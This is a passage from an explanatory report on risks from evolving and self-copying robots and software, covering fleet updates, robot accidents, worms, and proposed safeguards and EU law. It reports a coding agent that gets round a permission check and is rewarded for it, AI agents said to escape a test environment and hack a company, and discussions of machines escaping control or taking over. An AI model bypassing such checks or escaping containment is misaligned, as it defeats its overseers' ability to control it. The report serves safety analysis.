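Researchers can partly avoid this limit by building only the most promising designs. Hale and colleagues planned to run hundreds of simulated generations in the time needed to test one physical robot, and to let simulated and physical robots breed with each other. Such a system would be faster, but it would bring back the reality gap, which made two of GOLEM's three robots travel less than half their predicted distance.

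The limit also doesn't protect against new behaviour in existing robots. A company can send a faulty controller to thousands of them in minutes, and they can all do whatever their motors allow.

### How fast robots could multiply

According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, and about 4.66 million were in use, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. At that rate, the number in use doubles every eight years. The research firm Omdia estimates that only about 13,000 humanoid robots were shipped worldwide in 2025. Robots already help build other robots, for example in the factories of the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc, but they build to fixed designs and people run the supply chain.

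Robots that built their own factories could multiply much faster. In 1980, a NASA study group sketched a 100-tonne factory for the Moon that would build a copy of itself in a year. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought estimate that if AI did all the mental work and robots all the physical work, robots and their factories on Earth could double about once a year with present manufacturing technology, and faster later.

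If the number of industrial robots doubled every year, it would reach a billion in under eight years, compared with about 62 years at 9 per cent annual growth. But nobody has built a factory that copies itself, and both estimates assume that machines can take over every step, including mining and chipmaking. The slowest step would limit growth, so if chip production could grow by only 20 per cent a year, robot numbers could not double every year for long.

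Rapid growth in numbers would also not mean rapid evolution. If the industry doubled every year, eight years would include only about eight generations of factories, too few for blind selection to achieve much. The factories could switch to new designs more often, but the improvements would then come mainly from simulation and engineering. A self-building industry would therefore support the claim about wide spread more than the claim that many generations produce capable agents.

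### The case that evolving robots will stay under control

Fumiya Iida, who led the Cambridge experiment, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Is it dangerous to have robots evolving by themselves?* that evolving robots "are still, and will always be, within our expected boundaries and control". His reason was that engineers build technology piece by piece and understand how it works. According to the article, the process was repeated hundreds of times, but each run had only ten generations.

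The conclusion is sound for the mother robot, because its children could not build anything and no mutation could alter the arm, the glue supply or the program that chose the parents. But Iida's reason for it is weaker, since the same article describes designs and movements that surprised the researchers, who understood every cube but could not predict what a combination of cubes would do.

The word "always" is also hard to defend, because Iida saw no reason why later children could not become mothers themselves. Control would then depend on what people kept out of the robots' reach. Jelisavcic et al. and Hale et al. want all reproduction to go through a central facility that people can shut down. Lipson, quoted in Columbia Engineering's *Robot Metabolism*, acknowledges that self-reproducing robots bring to mind "some bad sci-fi scenarios", but argues that people cannot maintain all the machines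 they will come to rely on, so robots must learn to take care of themselves. A robot that can repair itself is more useful on a distant planet, but people can't stop it as easily by withholding spare parts.

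## What deployed robots and self-spreading software have shown

Accident studies, recall notices and news reports describe no deployed robot that evolves by open-ended selection, in which variants copy themselves and compete without a target set by people. This is only weak evidence that no such robot exists, because few of these documents explain how a robot's controller was made, and armies publish little about theirs. The closest reported cases are fleets of robots that learn from shared experience or receive the same software.

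### Fleets that learn together

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system in which up to 96 robots practise tasks while in use. The system pools their experience to improve a single controller, then sends it back to all of them. In one hour, 96 robots gather four days of practice. This stage needs no human demonstrations. Two related systems, SOP and LWD, also learn from people stepping in to correct a robot.

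Like the simulated robots that train one shared controller, these fleets do not evolve. The company that runs a fleet may keep a good version of the controller and drop a bad one, but that is breeding from very few candidates rather than evolution. The fact that the controller keeps changing after the robots start work matters more for safety than whether the fleet evolves.

### One update in every body

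A software fault can affect a whole fleet, as happened at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. In autumn 2025 its taxis drove past stopped school buses. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that 3,067 vehicles ran the faulty software and that Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations but no collisions, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a document filed with the US road-safety regulator. Waymo sent a correction to the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November, before formally deciding on a recall.

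Two more faults followed in 2026. According to NHTSA (2026), 3,791 Waymo vehicles could slow down for standing water on a fast road and then drive into it. Waymo had no permanent remedy at first, so it restricted driving in bad weather and changed the vehicles' maps. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that Waymo could work out which vehicles were affected because it owned them all. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) describes the other fault, which affected 3,871 vehicles. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes, began updating the software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June (NHTSA, 2026).

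Sharing software makes robots more likely to fail together, even if the average number of faulty robots stays the same. Suppose 3,000 robots have separately made controllers, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a dangerous fault. About three robots will have a fault. If all 3,000 run the same controller, there is a one in 1,000 chance that every robot has the fault, and otherwise none does. The average is three faulty robots in both cases, but only the shared controller has a realistic chance of making the whole fleet fail on the same day.

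Releasing an update in stages helps catch common faults, but it can miss rare ones. If 30 robots from a fleet of 3,000 run a new controller for a day, they work 720 hours in total. A fault that appears on average once in 10,000 hours has only about a 7 per cent chance of showing up in that time. Once the whole fleet has the update, it works 72,000 hours a day, and the same fault appears about seven times daily.

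An evolved controller could also reach a whole fleet of robots through a software update. If the controller had an unwanted trait that testing missed, thousands of robots would then have it, even though none had reproduced. The owner can often correct a shared fault within days by sending another update.

### Injuries at work

Robots that do not evolve have injured people for decades. The first recorded death caused by a robot in the United States was in 1979, when an arm that fetched parts struck a worker at a car plant. The robot kept working, and nobody found the body for half an hour.

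Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the official census of workplace deaths and found 41 that involved robots. Thirty-four of the robots were stationary. In 32 cases the robot hit or crushed the worker while moving under its own power, and 24 deaths happened during maintenance, often while somebody was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. There were 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, although annual robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000 over roughly the same period. The true number of deaths may be higher, because the census has no separate code for robots and Layne had to search by keyword.

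The South Korean news report *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026) describes a similar accident in September 2026. Staff at a food factory stopped a robot that stacks goods on pallets, dealt with a fault and told everyone to leave the area. Nobody noticed that one man was still inside, tidying the products on a pallet. The robot crushed him when it restarted, and he died four days later.

Nonfatal injuries from robots are far more common than deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot-related accidents in US reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mainly cutting off fingers or breaking bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking bones in the legs and feet.

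Suresh, Konda and colleagues examined 1,076 insurance claims, most of them for minor injuries, in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (2026). About 87 per cent involved robots fixed in one place and 6 per cent involved mobile ones. Contact with objects or equipment caused 58 per cent of the injuries, while 21 per cent came from strain, for instance when workers lifted parts, and 11 per cent from falls and slips. The robot had no power in at least 202 cases. Claims fell by 51 per cent over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards and technology probably contributed.

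Robots also take over dangerous work. *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*, published by the robot industry's federation, IFR, reports that growing use of robots in European industries between 2011 and 2019 was associated with falls of about 4.3 per cent in death rates and 3.2 per cent in injury rates. Other improvements in the same industries could explain part of these falls.

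### Humanoid robots in public

Factories traditionally keep robots behind fences, but companies now show humanoid robots to crowds. In February 2025 a Unitree H1, a Chinese robot that is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 47 kilograms, lunged at a spectator at a New Year festival in Tianjin. Staff intervened and nobody was hurt, according to OODA Loop's *Tianjin Robot Incident Raises Alarm Over Public Safety and Robotics*.

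Another H1 thrashed during a test and knocked over the computer controlling it before somebody cut the power. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) calls this an attack on an engineer, but attributes it to badly tuned balance software. Such software can produce violent movements without any aim. Suppose a robot leans one degree and corrects so strongly that it leans 1.2 degrees the other way. If every correction overshoots by the same proportion, the lean passes 38 degrees after 20 corrections, which take less than half a second at 50 corrections a second.

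Other robots have hit people:

- In December 2025 a Unitree G1, a smaller model, kicked an engineer while imitating human movements (OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025)).
- A humanoid collided with an elderly spectator in Chengdu and injured them, as OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) reports.
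- In June 2026 a humanoid performing martial-arts moves near children in Xinjiang, with no clear barrier, kicked a boy in the abdomen. The AI Incident Database records that he was not seriously hurt and that nobody established the cause.

In August 2026, several humanoid robots lost control while teams prepared for two robotics events in Beijing. Some crashed into barriers and at least one broke at the waist, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026). These cases can't be used to estimate an accident rate, because the OECD's monitor uses AI to summarise news stories and journalists favour dramatic videos.

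The causes are often uncertain too. *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns* (Ticong, 2026) describes a robot that pulled a student into a hug during a university show in Xi'an. A university staff member blamed the AI program, while the supplier suspected that drones had interfered with the robot's signals. The researcher Gao Huan rejected the idea that the robot had become aware, and asked why it could still touch somebody after it started behaving abnormally. None of these accounts attributes an accident to a language model.

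### What accidents can reveal about evolved controllers

None of these accounts identifies an evolved controller either, but one would be hard to find in these records. Suresh and colleagues, for example, noted whether a robot could move around, stood in a cage or had power, but not how its controller was made. The records therefore cannot show how rare evolved controllers are or whether they are more or less safe than other controllers.

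Even a record with no deaths might be only weak evidence that evolved controllers are as safe as ordinary ones. Suppose ordinary robots cause one death per 100,000 years of operation, and 1,000 robots with evolved controllers work for ten years without a death. If the evolved controllers were ten times as dangerous, the expected number of deaths would be one, and the chance of seeing none would still be 37 per cent.

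The accidents do support the claim that a robot body turns unwanted traits into physical harm. A strong arm following an ordinary program can kill someone in its path, so an evolved controller would need neither intelligence nor hostility to do the same. For the same reason, a fence or a power switch protects people however the controller was made, as long as the controller cannot override it. Both are harder to use with a robot that walks through a crowd.

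### How far worms and viruses spread

Computer viruses and worms provide the longest record of self-copying software in the wild. Unlike Tierra and Avida, they can copy themselves on other people's computers, and they have done so since the 1980s. A virus hides in a program or file and usually spreads when somebody opens it, while a worm spreads across a network by itself.

In 1988, a worm written by Robert Morris, a graduate student, disrupted the ARPA network. By a rough estimate, it reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then connected to the internet. Morris had included a check meant to stop extra copies from running on the same machine. But he feared that people would fake the signal that a copy was already running, so he made one copy in seven ignore it. Copies piled up until many computers could do little except run them.

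Slammer, a worm released in January 2003, initially doubled in number every 8.5 seconds. It infected at least 75,000 computers and reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. At its initial rate it would have reached 75,000 in about two minutes and 20 seconds, but its copies clogged the networks and slowed its spread.

Self-spreading software has also disrupted physical work. WannaCry, which locked people's files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in May 2017. Renault halted production at several factories, and English hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

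### Authors made most of the changes

These programs copied themselves quickly through many generations but evolved little. Slammer's copies were identical, so selection had no variation to act on. People made most of the new versions of other worms. Conficker's creators released several versions of the worm, which infected millions of computers, between November 2008 and April 2009, partly in response to attempts to stop it. WannaCry stopped spreading wherever it could reach a certain web address, which a security researcher registered. Within days, other people had edited copies of the worm to check for a different address.

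Antivirus software exerts selection on malware by removing the versions it recognises and leaving the rest. But nearly all the variation comes from malware authors, who study what failed before they write the next version, so the process resembles selective breeding more than natural evolution.

Some computer viruses alter their own code, as Boudry notes. Usually, the programmer has written a routine that disguises each copy differently without changing how the virus behaves. This makes the virus harder to recognise, but it doesn't produce a range of new abilities for selection to act on.

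Viruses have also changed by accident. In the 1990s, faults in Microsoft Word damaged some of the viruses in documents, and a few of the damaged copies continued to spread. These viruses had variation and inheritance. But still working after losing some code is very different from gaining a new ability. Viruses are also written in the fragile kind of code that Ray avoided in Tierra.

### Why the outbreaks ended

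A worm with fixed code can infect only computers that have the weaknesses it was written to exploit. Slammer used a single weakness in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had released a patch for it six months before the worm appeared, and Slammer could not switch to another weakness when a computer was patched. It also ran only in memory, so restarting a computer removed it, and network operators could block the traffic it used.

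Containing self-copying software has not always eradicated it. Conficker survived for years on computers that nobody updated, long after its makers had stopped releasing new versions, but it did not become steadily more capable.

### An arms race or a takeover?

Boudry expects escaped AI to lead to an arms race rather than a takeover, based on computer viruses, the closest analogue he sees. A new virus has an advantage until defenders recognise it, but they then catch up long before it has infected every computer. He allows one exception for a system that improves itself so quickly that a small lead becomes permanent before people can respond, but he finds this very implausible.

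The Slammer worm weakens part of the comparison, because it reached nearly every computer it could infect before defenders could stop it. The other computers escaped because they did not have the weakness it exploited. The arms race has stayed manageable partly because each worm could attack only some machines and people had time to repair them.

The main objection is that worms did not improve themselves. Software that could find new weaknesses and rewrite its own code would not need a person to update it after each defeat. In the reported Hugging Face incident, AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company. The history of worms is therefore good evidence about how fast copies can spread and how people stop them, but weak evidence about how people would fare against software that learns from its failures. Defenders could also use such software, so the objection does not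 make a takeover likely.

Computers on the internet run many different programs, which limited how many machines each worm could infect. Robots in a fleet often run the same software, so if one has a weakness that a worm can use, most of the others probably have it too. The owner could repair the whole fleet with one update, but only if the robots still accepted the owner's updates. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, finds that each ability added to a robot, from sensing to planning and memory, brings new weaknesses.

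## Hazard analyses, safeguards and law for machines that change themselves

Most safety rules for machines assume that a manufacturer designs a machine, tests it and then sells copies that behave the same way. That assumption fails for a robot whose behaviour, or even body, changes after testing. Researchers have proposed safeguards for such machines, and the European Union has passed a law that covers some of them.

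### People who design the process

Eiben and colleagues describe robot evolution as "second order engineering", in which people design an evolutionary process that produces robots, rather than designing the robots themselves. They argue that this weakens human control in two ways. First, evolution produces many failures for every success, so an automatic workshop would build many arbitrary robots, some of them perhaps harmful. Second, important changes tend to arise when an existing part takes on a new function, and nobody can predict when this will happen or how large the effect will be.

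They name three risks. Multiplication is the risk that robots reproduce so fast that they use up space, energy or raw materials. Maladaptation is the risk that a trait helps with the assigned task but harms people. The robots that cut up car tyres for rubber are one example, and in the worst case robots might injure people who got in their way. Domination is the risk that robots that are stronger, better informed or more even-tempered than people gradually come to arrange people's lives, much as a parent who foresees danger limits where a child can go. This could happen even if the robots were not selected for power. People might not be physically harmed, but they would lose some of their freedom to decide.

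Eiben and colleagues consider serious harm from animal-level intelligence in a strong body more plausible than harm from superintelligence, because that combination could be enough. Robots with little individual ability might also achieve a lot together, as ants and wasps do. The accident record supports the claim that strong bodies can be dangerous, but the case for domination is weaker. Eiben and colleagues give no evidence that evolution would lead to domination, and people could become just as dependent on a robot that engineers designed.

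### Three safeguards and their weak points

The main proposed safeguard is a central reproduction facility, the only place where new robots can be made. Its staff could count the robots, limit how many they make per day and test each one before release. They could also inspect a new genotype before building the robot and delete it if it failed a safety check. A stop switch would shut down all reproduction.

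The switch could fail if robots found another way to reproduce, which Eiben and colleagues call the "Jurassic Park scenario" and think very unlikely. As a remedy, they propose making every robot depend on an ingredient whose supply people control. Chips would serve this purpose today. The switch also only prevents new robots from being made, so people would need a separate way to stop robots already outside.

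The second safeguard is to use simulations to predict where evolution is heading, so that people can intervene early. Eiben and colleagues admit that nobody can yet model a population of physical robots evolving in a changing environment, and that exact prediction may never be possible, but they argue that weather and epidemic forecasts are useful without being exact. Forecasts would also need data from the robots, which might evolve to stop sharing it. A compulsory recorder in every robot, like an aircraft's flight recorder, would partly solve this.

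The third safeguard is to build in values, for example by making robots with no tendency to reproduce outside the facility. Mutation can remove such a trait, as de Garis pointed out in 1989. If 1 per cent of offspring lost it in each generation and the loss did not affect reproduction, only about 60 per cent of the robots would still have it after 50 generations. Eiben and colleagues therefore want staff to screen every new robot, and engineers to find ways of fixing some values permanently while other features evolve. Screening would stop the decline, except for losses that the test could not detect.

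They also describe how control could fail because people grow fond of robots, but offer no specific remedy. Big eyes or appealing sounds could become an evolutionary advantage, because somebody might give a lovable robot extra energy, let it reproduce or hesitate to switch it off. People might also come to see evolved robots as a form of life and object to the stop switch on moral grounds.

### Updating a robot that is already at work

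A robot can change after testing without belonging to an evolving population. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways for a humanoid to keep improving from its own experience. The paper calls this self-evolution, but most of the methods update one robot's software without competition between variants.

Their framework separates two loops. In the fast loop, which takes milliseconds to seconds, the robot reads its sensors and moves while its software stays fixed. In the slow loop, which takes hours to months, the robot's experience is used to change its controller, perception, memory, planning or internal model of its body. In simplified form, the slow loop should maximise

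task performance − a × (cost of changing too fast to check) − b × (cost of losing old skills)

where a and b are weights that people choose. The robot must also stay within a set of safe states throughout.

Nguyen and colleagues organise the protection of the slow loop into five layers:

1. A limit on the size of each update, so that people can detect and reverse a harmful one.
2. A trial in a simulator or a learned model of the world before the update reaches the robot.
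3. A rule that no update may weaken a protected set of safety skills.
4. A comparison of the robot's changing goals with what its operator and users want.
5. Human power to pause the updates, restore an earlier version and lock critical parts. This layer surrounds the whole process and is the only one that still works after an update has gone in.

The rule about safety skills is needed because an average score can hide the loss of a rarely used skill. Suppose a robot has to make an emergency stop in one task out of 10,000. If an update lowers its success rate at emergency stops from 99 to 50 per cent, its overall success rate falls by only 0.005 percentage points. A small improvement at ordinary tasks would more than offset that drop.

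Shao and colleagues saw software agents become unsafe through four routes: model, memory, tools and workflow. Nguyen and colleagues add drift of the body, a risk that software agents do not face. A robot's body changes as joints wear, sensors lose accuracy and people replace parts. If the robot's internal model of its body is out of date, the simulator tests each update on a body that no longer matches the real one, so an update can pass the trial and fail on the real robot.

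Nguyen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of each update according to how uncertain the system is about its predictions. For example, after somebody replaces a robot's gripper, the robot's predictions about grasping become unreliable, so the system should allow only small corrections and test them again after a few attempts. As the predictions improve, it can allow larger changes. This works only if the system estimates its own uncertainty accurately.

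They also propose four measures that follow a robot over time. Suppose a robot completes 100 tasks a day until its gripper is replaced, and then completes 60, 75, 90 and 98 on the next four days. If recovery means getting back to 95 per cent of the old level, the robot recovers three days after the first bad day, so its adaptation rate is one-third per day. The transient cost is the total work lost, which is 40 + 25 + 10 + 2 = 77 tasks. The forgetting rate is the average drop in old skills from their best level, and the safety-regression rate is the share of update steps at which the robot is outside its permitted limits.

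A single test can't replace these measures, because a robot that partly chooses its own tasks may score well by avoiding those it would fail. Nguyen and colleagues found no benchmark that tests whether a humanoid can improve from experience while its surroundings and body both change. They think engineers could build one largely from existing simulators and datasets.

### What restoring old software cannot undo

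Restoring an earlier version, the usual remedy for a bad software update, repairs a robot's software but not the physical damage the update caused. Suppose an update makes a humanoid swing its arm too far and break a man's wrist. Restoring the old controller may prevent a second injury, but it can't undo the first. If the robot also fell and bent its leg in the accident, the old controller may no longer work properly, because engineers tuned it for a straight leg.

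Detecting faults quickly therefore matters more than it does for most software. In the fleet of 3,000 robots described earlier, a rare fault occurred about seven times a day, so it would occur about 14 times if the owner took two days to notice it and restore the old version.

The fault may also have spread into other software. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that finds a way round a permission check, stores it as a reusable skill and gets high scores for using it. A model trained on records of that work may learn the same shortcut, and deleting the stored skill would not remove the shortcut from the model. The same could happen in a fleet whose robots learn from shared experience, so the owner would have to trace every controller trained on the faulty data.

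Gong and colleagues recommend that developers check and authorise updates independently, record where each change came from and plan for recovery. They also recommend putting security checks into selection, so that a candidate that breaks a rule never becomes a parent. Nguyen and colleagues find that developers increasingly keep changes separate from the main model, in prompts, small add-on modules or readable reward code. People can inspect and remove these more easily than changes spread across millions of parameters.

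### Thresholds or complete control of copying?

To judge whether an AI system could evolve, Rana and Singh want regulators to assess five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances without people;
- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or other features persist in later versions;
- whether it has ways to vary, such as rewriting its code or merging with other models;
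- whether anything selects among the variants, such as benchmarks, user engagement, sales or success at evading controls;
- whether it can act on its surroundings through web browsers, cloud computers, robots or institutions.

The first four closely match the conditions for evolution in any population, and the last concerns how much such a population could do. The customer-service agents in the earlier example, which their company unintentionally bred to give refunds too easily, would have inheritance, variation and selection. But they could not copy themselves, so the company could end the process by changing how it chose which ones to copy.

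Rana and Singh propose requiring developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, a history of each variant's prompts, memories, tools, add-on modules and reward models. Release would also depend on several conditions. Agents could not obtain cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision. Every variant would run in an isolated environment, carry a digital signature that people could revoke, and pass shutdown tests set in advance, including tests in unfamiliar conditions. A separate system would log risky actions.

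Although Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, most of these conditions are yes-or-no rules. A numerical threshold would help where copying is possible but limited. One candidate is the average number of surviving copies each program leaves. If that average is below one, the population shrinks, as in the earlier example of network operators. Regulators could set a limit well below one, but measuring the average in advance would require realistic tests of how a program spreads.

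According to a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want a stricter safeguard. They call for central human control over the reproduction of AI systems that is "absolute and complete", because imperfect control would select for systems that escape it. A threshold is imperfect in this way because variants that stay just under it can keep spreading.

But complete control is hard to define, let alone enforce. Starting a second instance of a program on a server is copying, and so is sending an update to 3,000 taxis. A regulator would need something like Rana and Singh's five properties to decide which copying to control. It would also have to enforce its rules on everyone who has already downloaded a model. Complete control is more realistic for robot bodies, because factories and chip supplies are far easier to monitor than files. The two proposals can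 therefore work together, with strict central control over machines that build machines and graded thresholds for software.

### Which safeguards people have tested

| Safeguard | State of testing |
|---|---|
| Limits on what a controller may learn | A Unitree G1 humanoid learned to climb stairs and avoid obstacles with safety limits built into its training |
| Trials in a simulator or learned model | In common use for controllers, but not shown to stay reliable over years of wear |
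| Protected safety skills | Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid system that enforces them |
| Automatic checks against written rules | ShieldAgent, a monitor for software agents, caught 90.1 per cent of violations; a version for robot updates is only an idea |
| Protective falling | Engineers tested SafeFall on a full-size humanoid in falls caused by a rope, at 3 metres per second |
| Central reproduction | Laboratories have built robots in one place, but none of those robots could have reproduced elsewhere |
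| Prediction of robot evolution, inherited values | Only proposed |
| Lineage records and evolvability thresholds for AI agents | Only proposed |

The successful tests are also fairly small. In one, a G1 crossed a 20-centimetre-wide beam in all 20 attempts, using a learned controller together with a planner that engineers could inspect. A robot that failed one crossing in ten would still have about a 12 per cent chance of doing the same. ShieldAgent missed about one violation in ten, which is too many if each one could injure somebody. All the humanoid tests measured a controller over a short period, whereas the proposed safeguards have to work through a long series of updates.

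### The EU's rules for "self-evolving" machines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, has rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". It takes effect on 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. As of early December 2026, manufacturers still work under the directive.

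The Regulation applies to most machinery sold or used in the EU, including machines that a company makes for itself, so a company that bred robots for its own warehouse would count as their manufacturer. If each new robot had a different body, the company would probably have to assess each design before using it, which would slow evolution considerably. But the Regulation excludes weapons, machinery designed for military or police use, and most motor vehicles. It also excludes machinery designed for research and used temporarily in laboratories. Most of the experiments with evolving robots would therefore be exempt, as would the self-reproducing war machines that Farmer and Belin feared.

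For machines with self-evolving behaviour, manufacturers have these main duties:

- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Where software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for one year.
- Where relevant, the machine must respond to people appropriately and tell its operators what it is about to do and why.

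Other duties apply to all machinery but matter especially for machines that change themselves. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once somebody has given the stop command. Manufacturers must make it possible to keep a log of safety-software versions for five years.

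The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of products that need approval from an independent body before sale. One is safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. Another is machinery with such systems built in, though the approval requirement covers only those systems, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains. Manufacturers can assess most other products themselves. The European Union justifies the stricter treatment by saying that these systems depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and connect to other devices.

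The requirement for outside approval applies only to systems that perform a safety function. A learning system that stops a robot arm when somebody comes near needs approval, but a learning controller that moves the arm may not, even though the arm could hurt people. The requirement also exempts software that cannot learn or evolve. It is unclear how this exemption would apply to a controller that evolved in a simulator and stopped changing before sale, because the Regulation's definitions do not include self-evolving behaviour.

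A more basic difficulty is that evolution often produces behaviour that nobody foresaw or intended. Under a passage of the Regulation quoted by IBF Solutions, a company that advises on machine safety, the risk assessment must include hazards foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. If a later change is unplanned, creates a hazard and requires new protective measures, it can count as a "substantial modification", and whoever makes it must have the machine assessed again. This rule works when an engineer installs new software, but it is harder to say who made a change that comes from the robot's own learning. The limits on task and movement space are more useful here, because they apply however the behaviour arose.

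### How the AI Act fits in

The EU's AI Act also has rules for high-risk AI, including AI used as a safety component in machinery. To avoid overlap with the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the two laws relate in July 2026. Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, covering matters such as risk management, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

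The rules on self-evolving behaviour may therefore apply without these additions for up to a year and a half after January 2027. Until technical standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. Shortly before the change became law, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and also consider the latest science if they want to avoid liability.

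### Standards for robots

Technical standards turn such general duties into detailed tests. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers robots that assist people in daily life. Nguyen and colleagues object that robot safety standards assume a robot's behaviour is fixed and certified before use. They find no clear procedure for recertifying a robot as it changes, and no agreed way to audit a change afterwards. They suggest approving each update instead of each action, and turning safety standards into rules that a computer can check.

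Cutting the power to a factory arm usually makes it safe, but a humanoid without power falls over. If the centre of mass of a 70-kilogram robot drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules, nearly 16 times the robot's kinetic energy when walking at one metre per second. Under the Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop must not create additional risks and may trigger protective movements, so a humanoid could crouch before switching off. If the crouch depends on a learned controller, crouching becomes one of the safety skills that later updates must not weaken.

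### Who is responsible when nobody designed the behaviour?

Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine does harm and nobody seems to be the right person to hold responsible. *Ethical dilemmas related to the robot evolution* (Maternowska, 2023) describes four kinds, following the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci. First, there may be nobody to blame for a crash that nobody could have foreseen. Second, a doctor may be unable to explain a diagnosis made with AI. Third, officials may rely on a private company's system that the public cannot examine. Fourth, engineers may not realise that preventing harm is part of their job, or may have no incentive to prevent it.

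Maternowska notes that large organisations produced such gaps long before machines could learn, because many people contribute to a decision and no single person is at fault. Courts can order a company to pay compensation without finding any one employee at fault, which suggests a similar answer for machines that learn.

Eiben and colleagues favour a two-part test developed by Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. A system must follow human interests, and at least one person must understand both how it works and why it matters morally. Central reproduction and monitoring would help with the first condition. Robot evolution cannot yet meet the second, because nobody understands the process well enough. Eiben and colleagues also doubt whether the people who design the genetic code and mutation rules can be responsible for what appears several generations later.

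European law is clearer on compensation. Under the Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, an injured person must prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. A manufacturer may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and this defence could matter for evolved behaviour.

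Proving what went wrong may be harder. An injured person generally has three years to bring a claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. But the Machinery Regulation requires records of a self-evolving machine's safety decisions to be kept for only one year, and only so that manufacturers can show national authorities that they complied.
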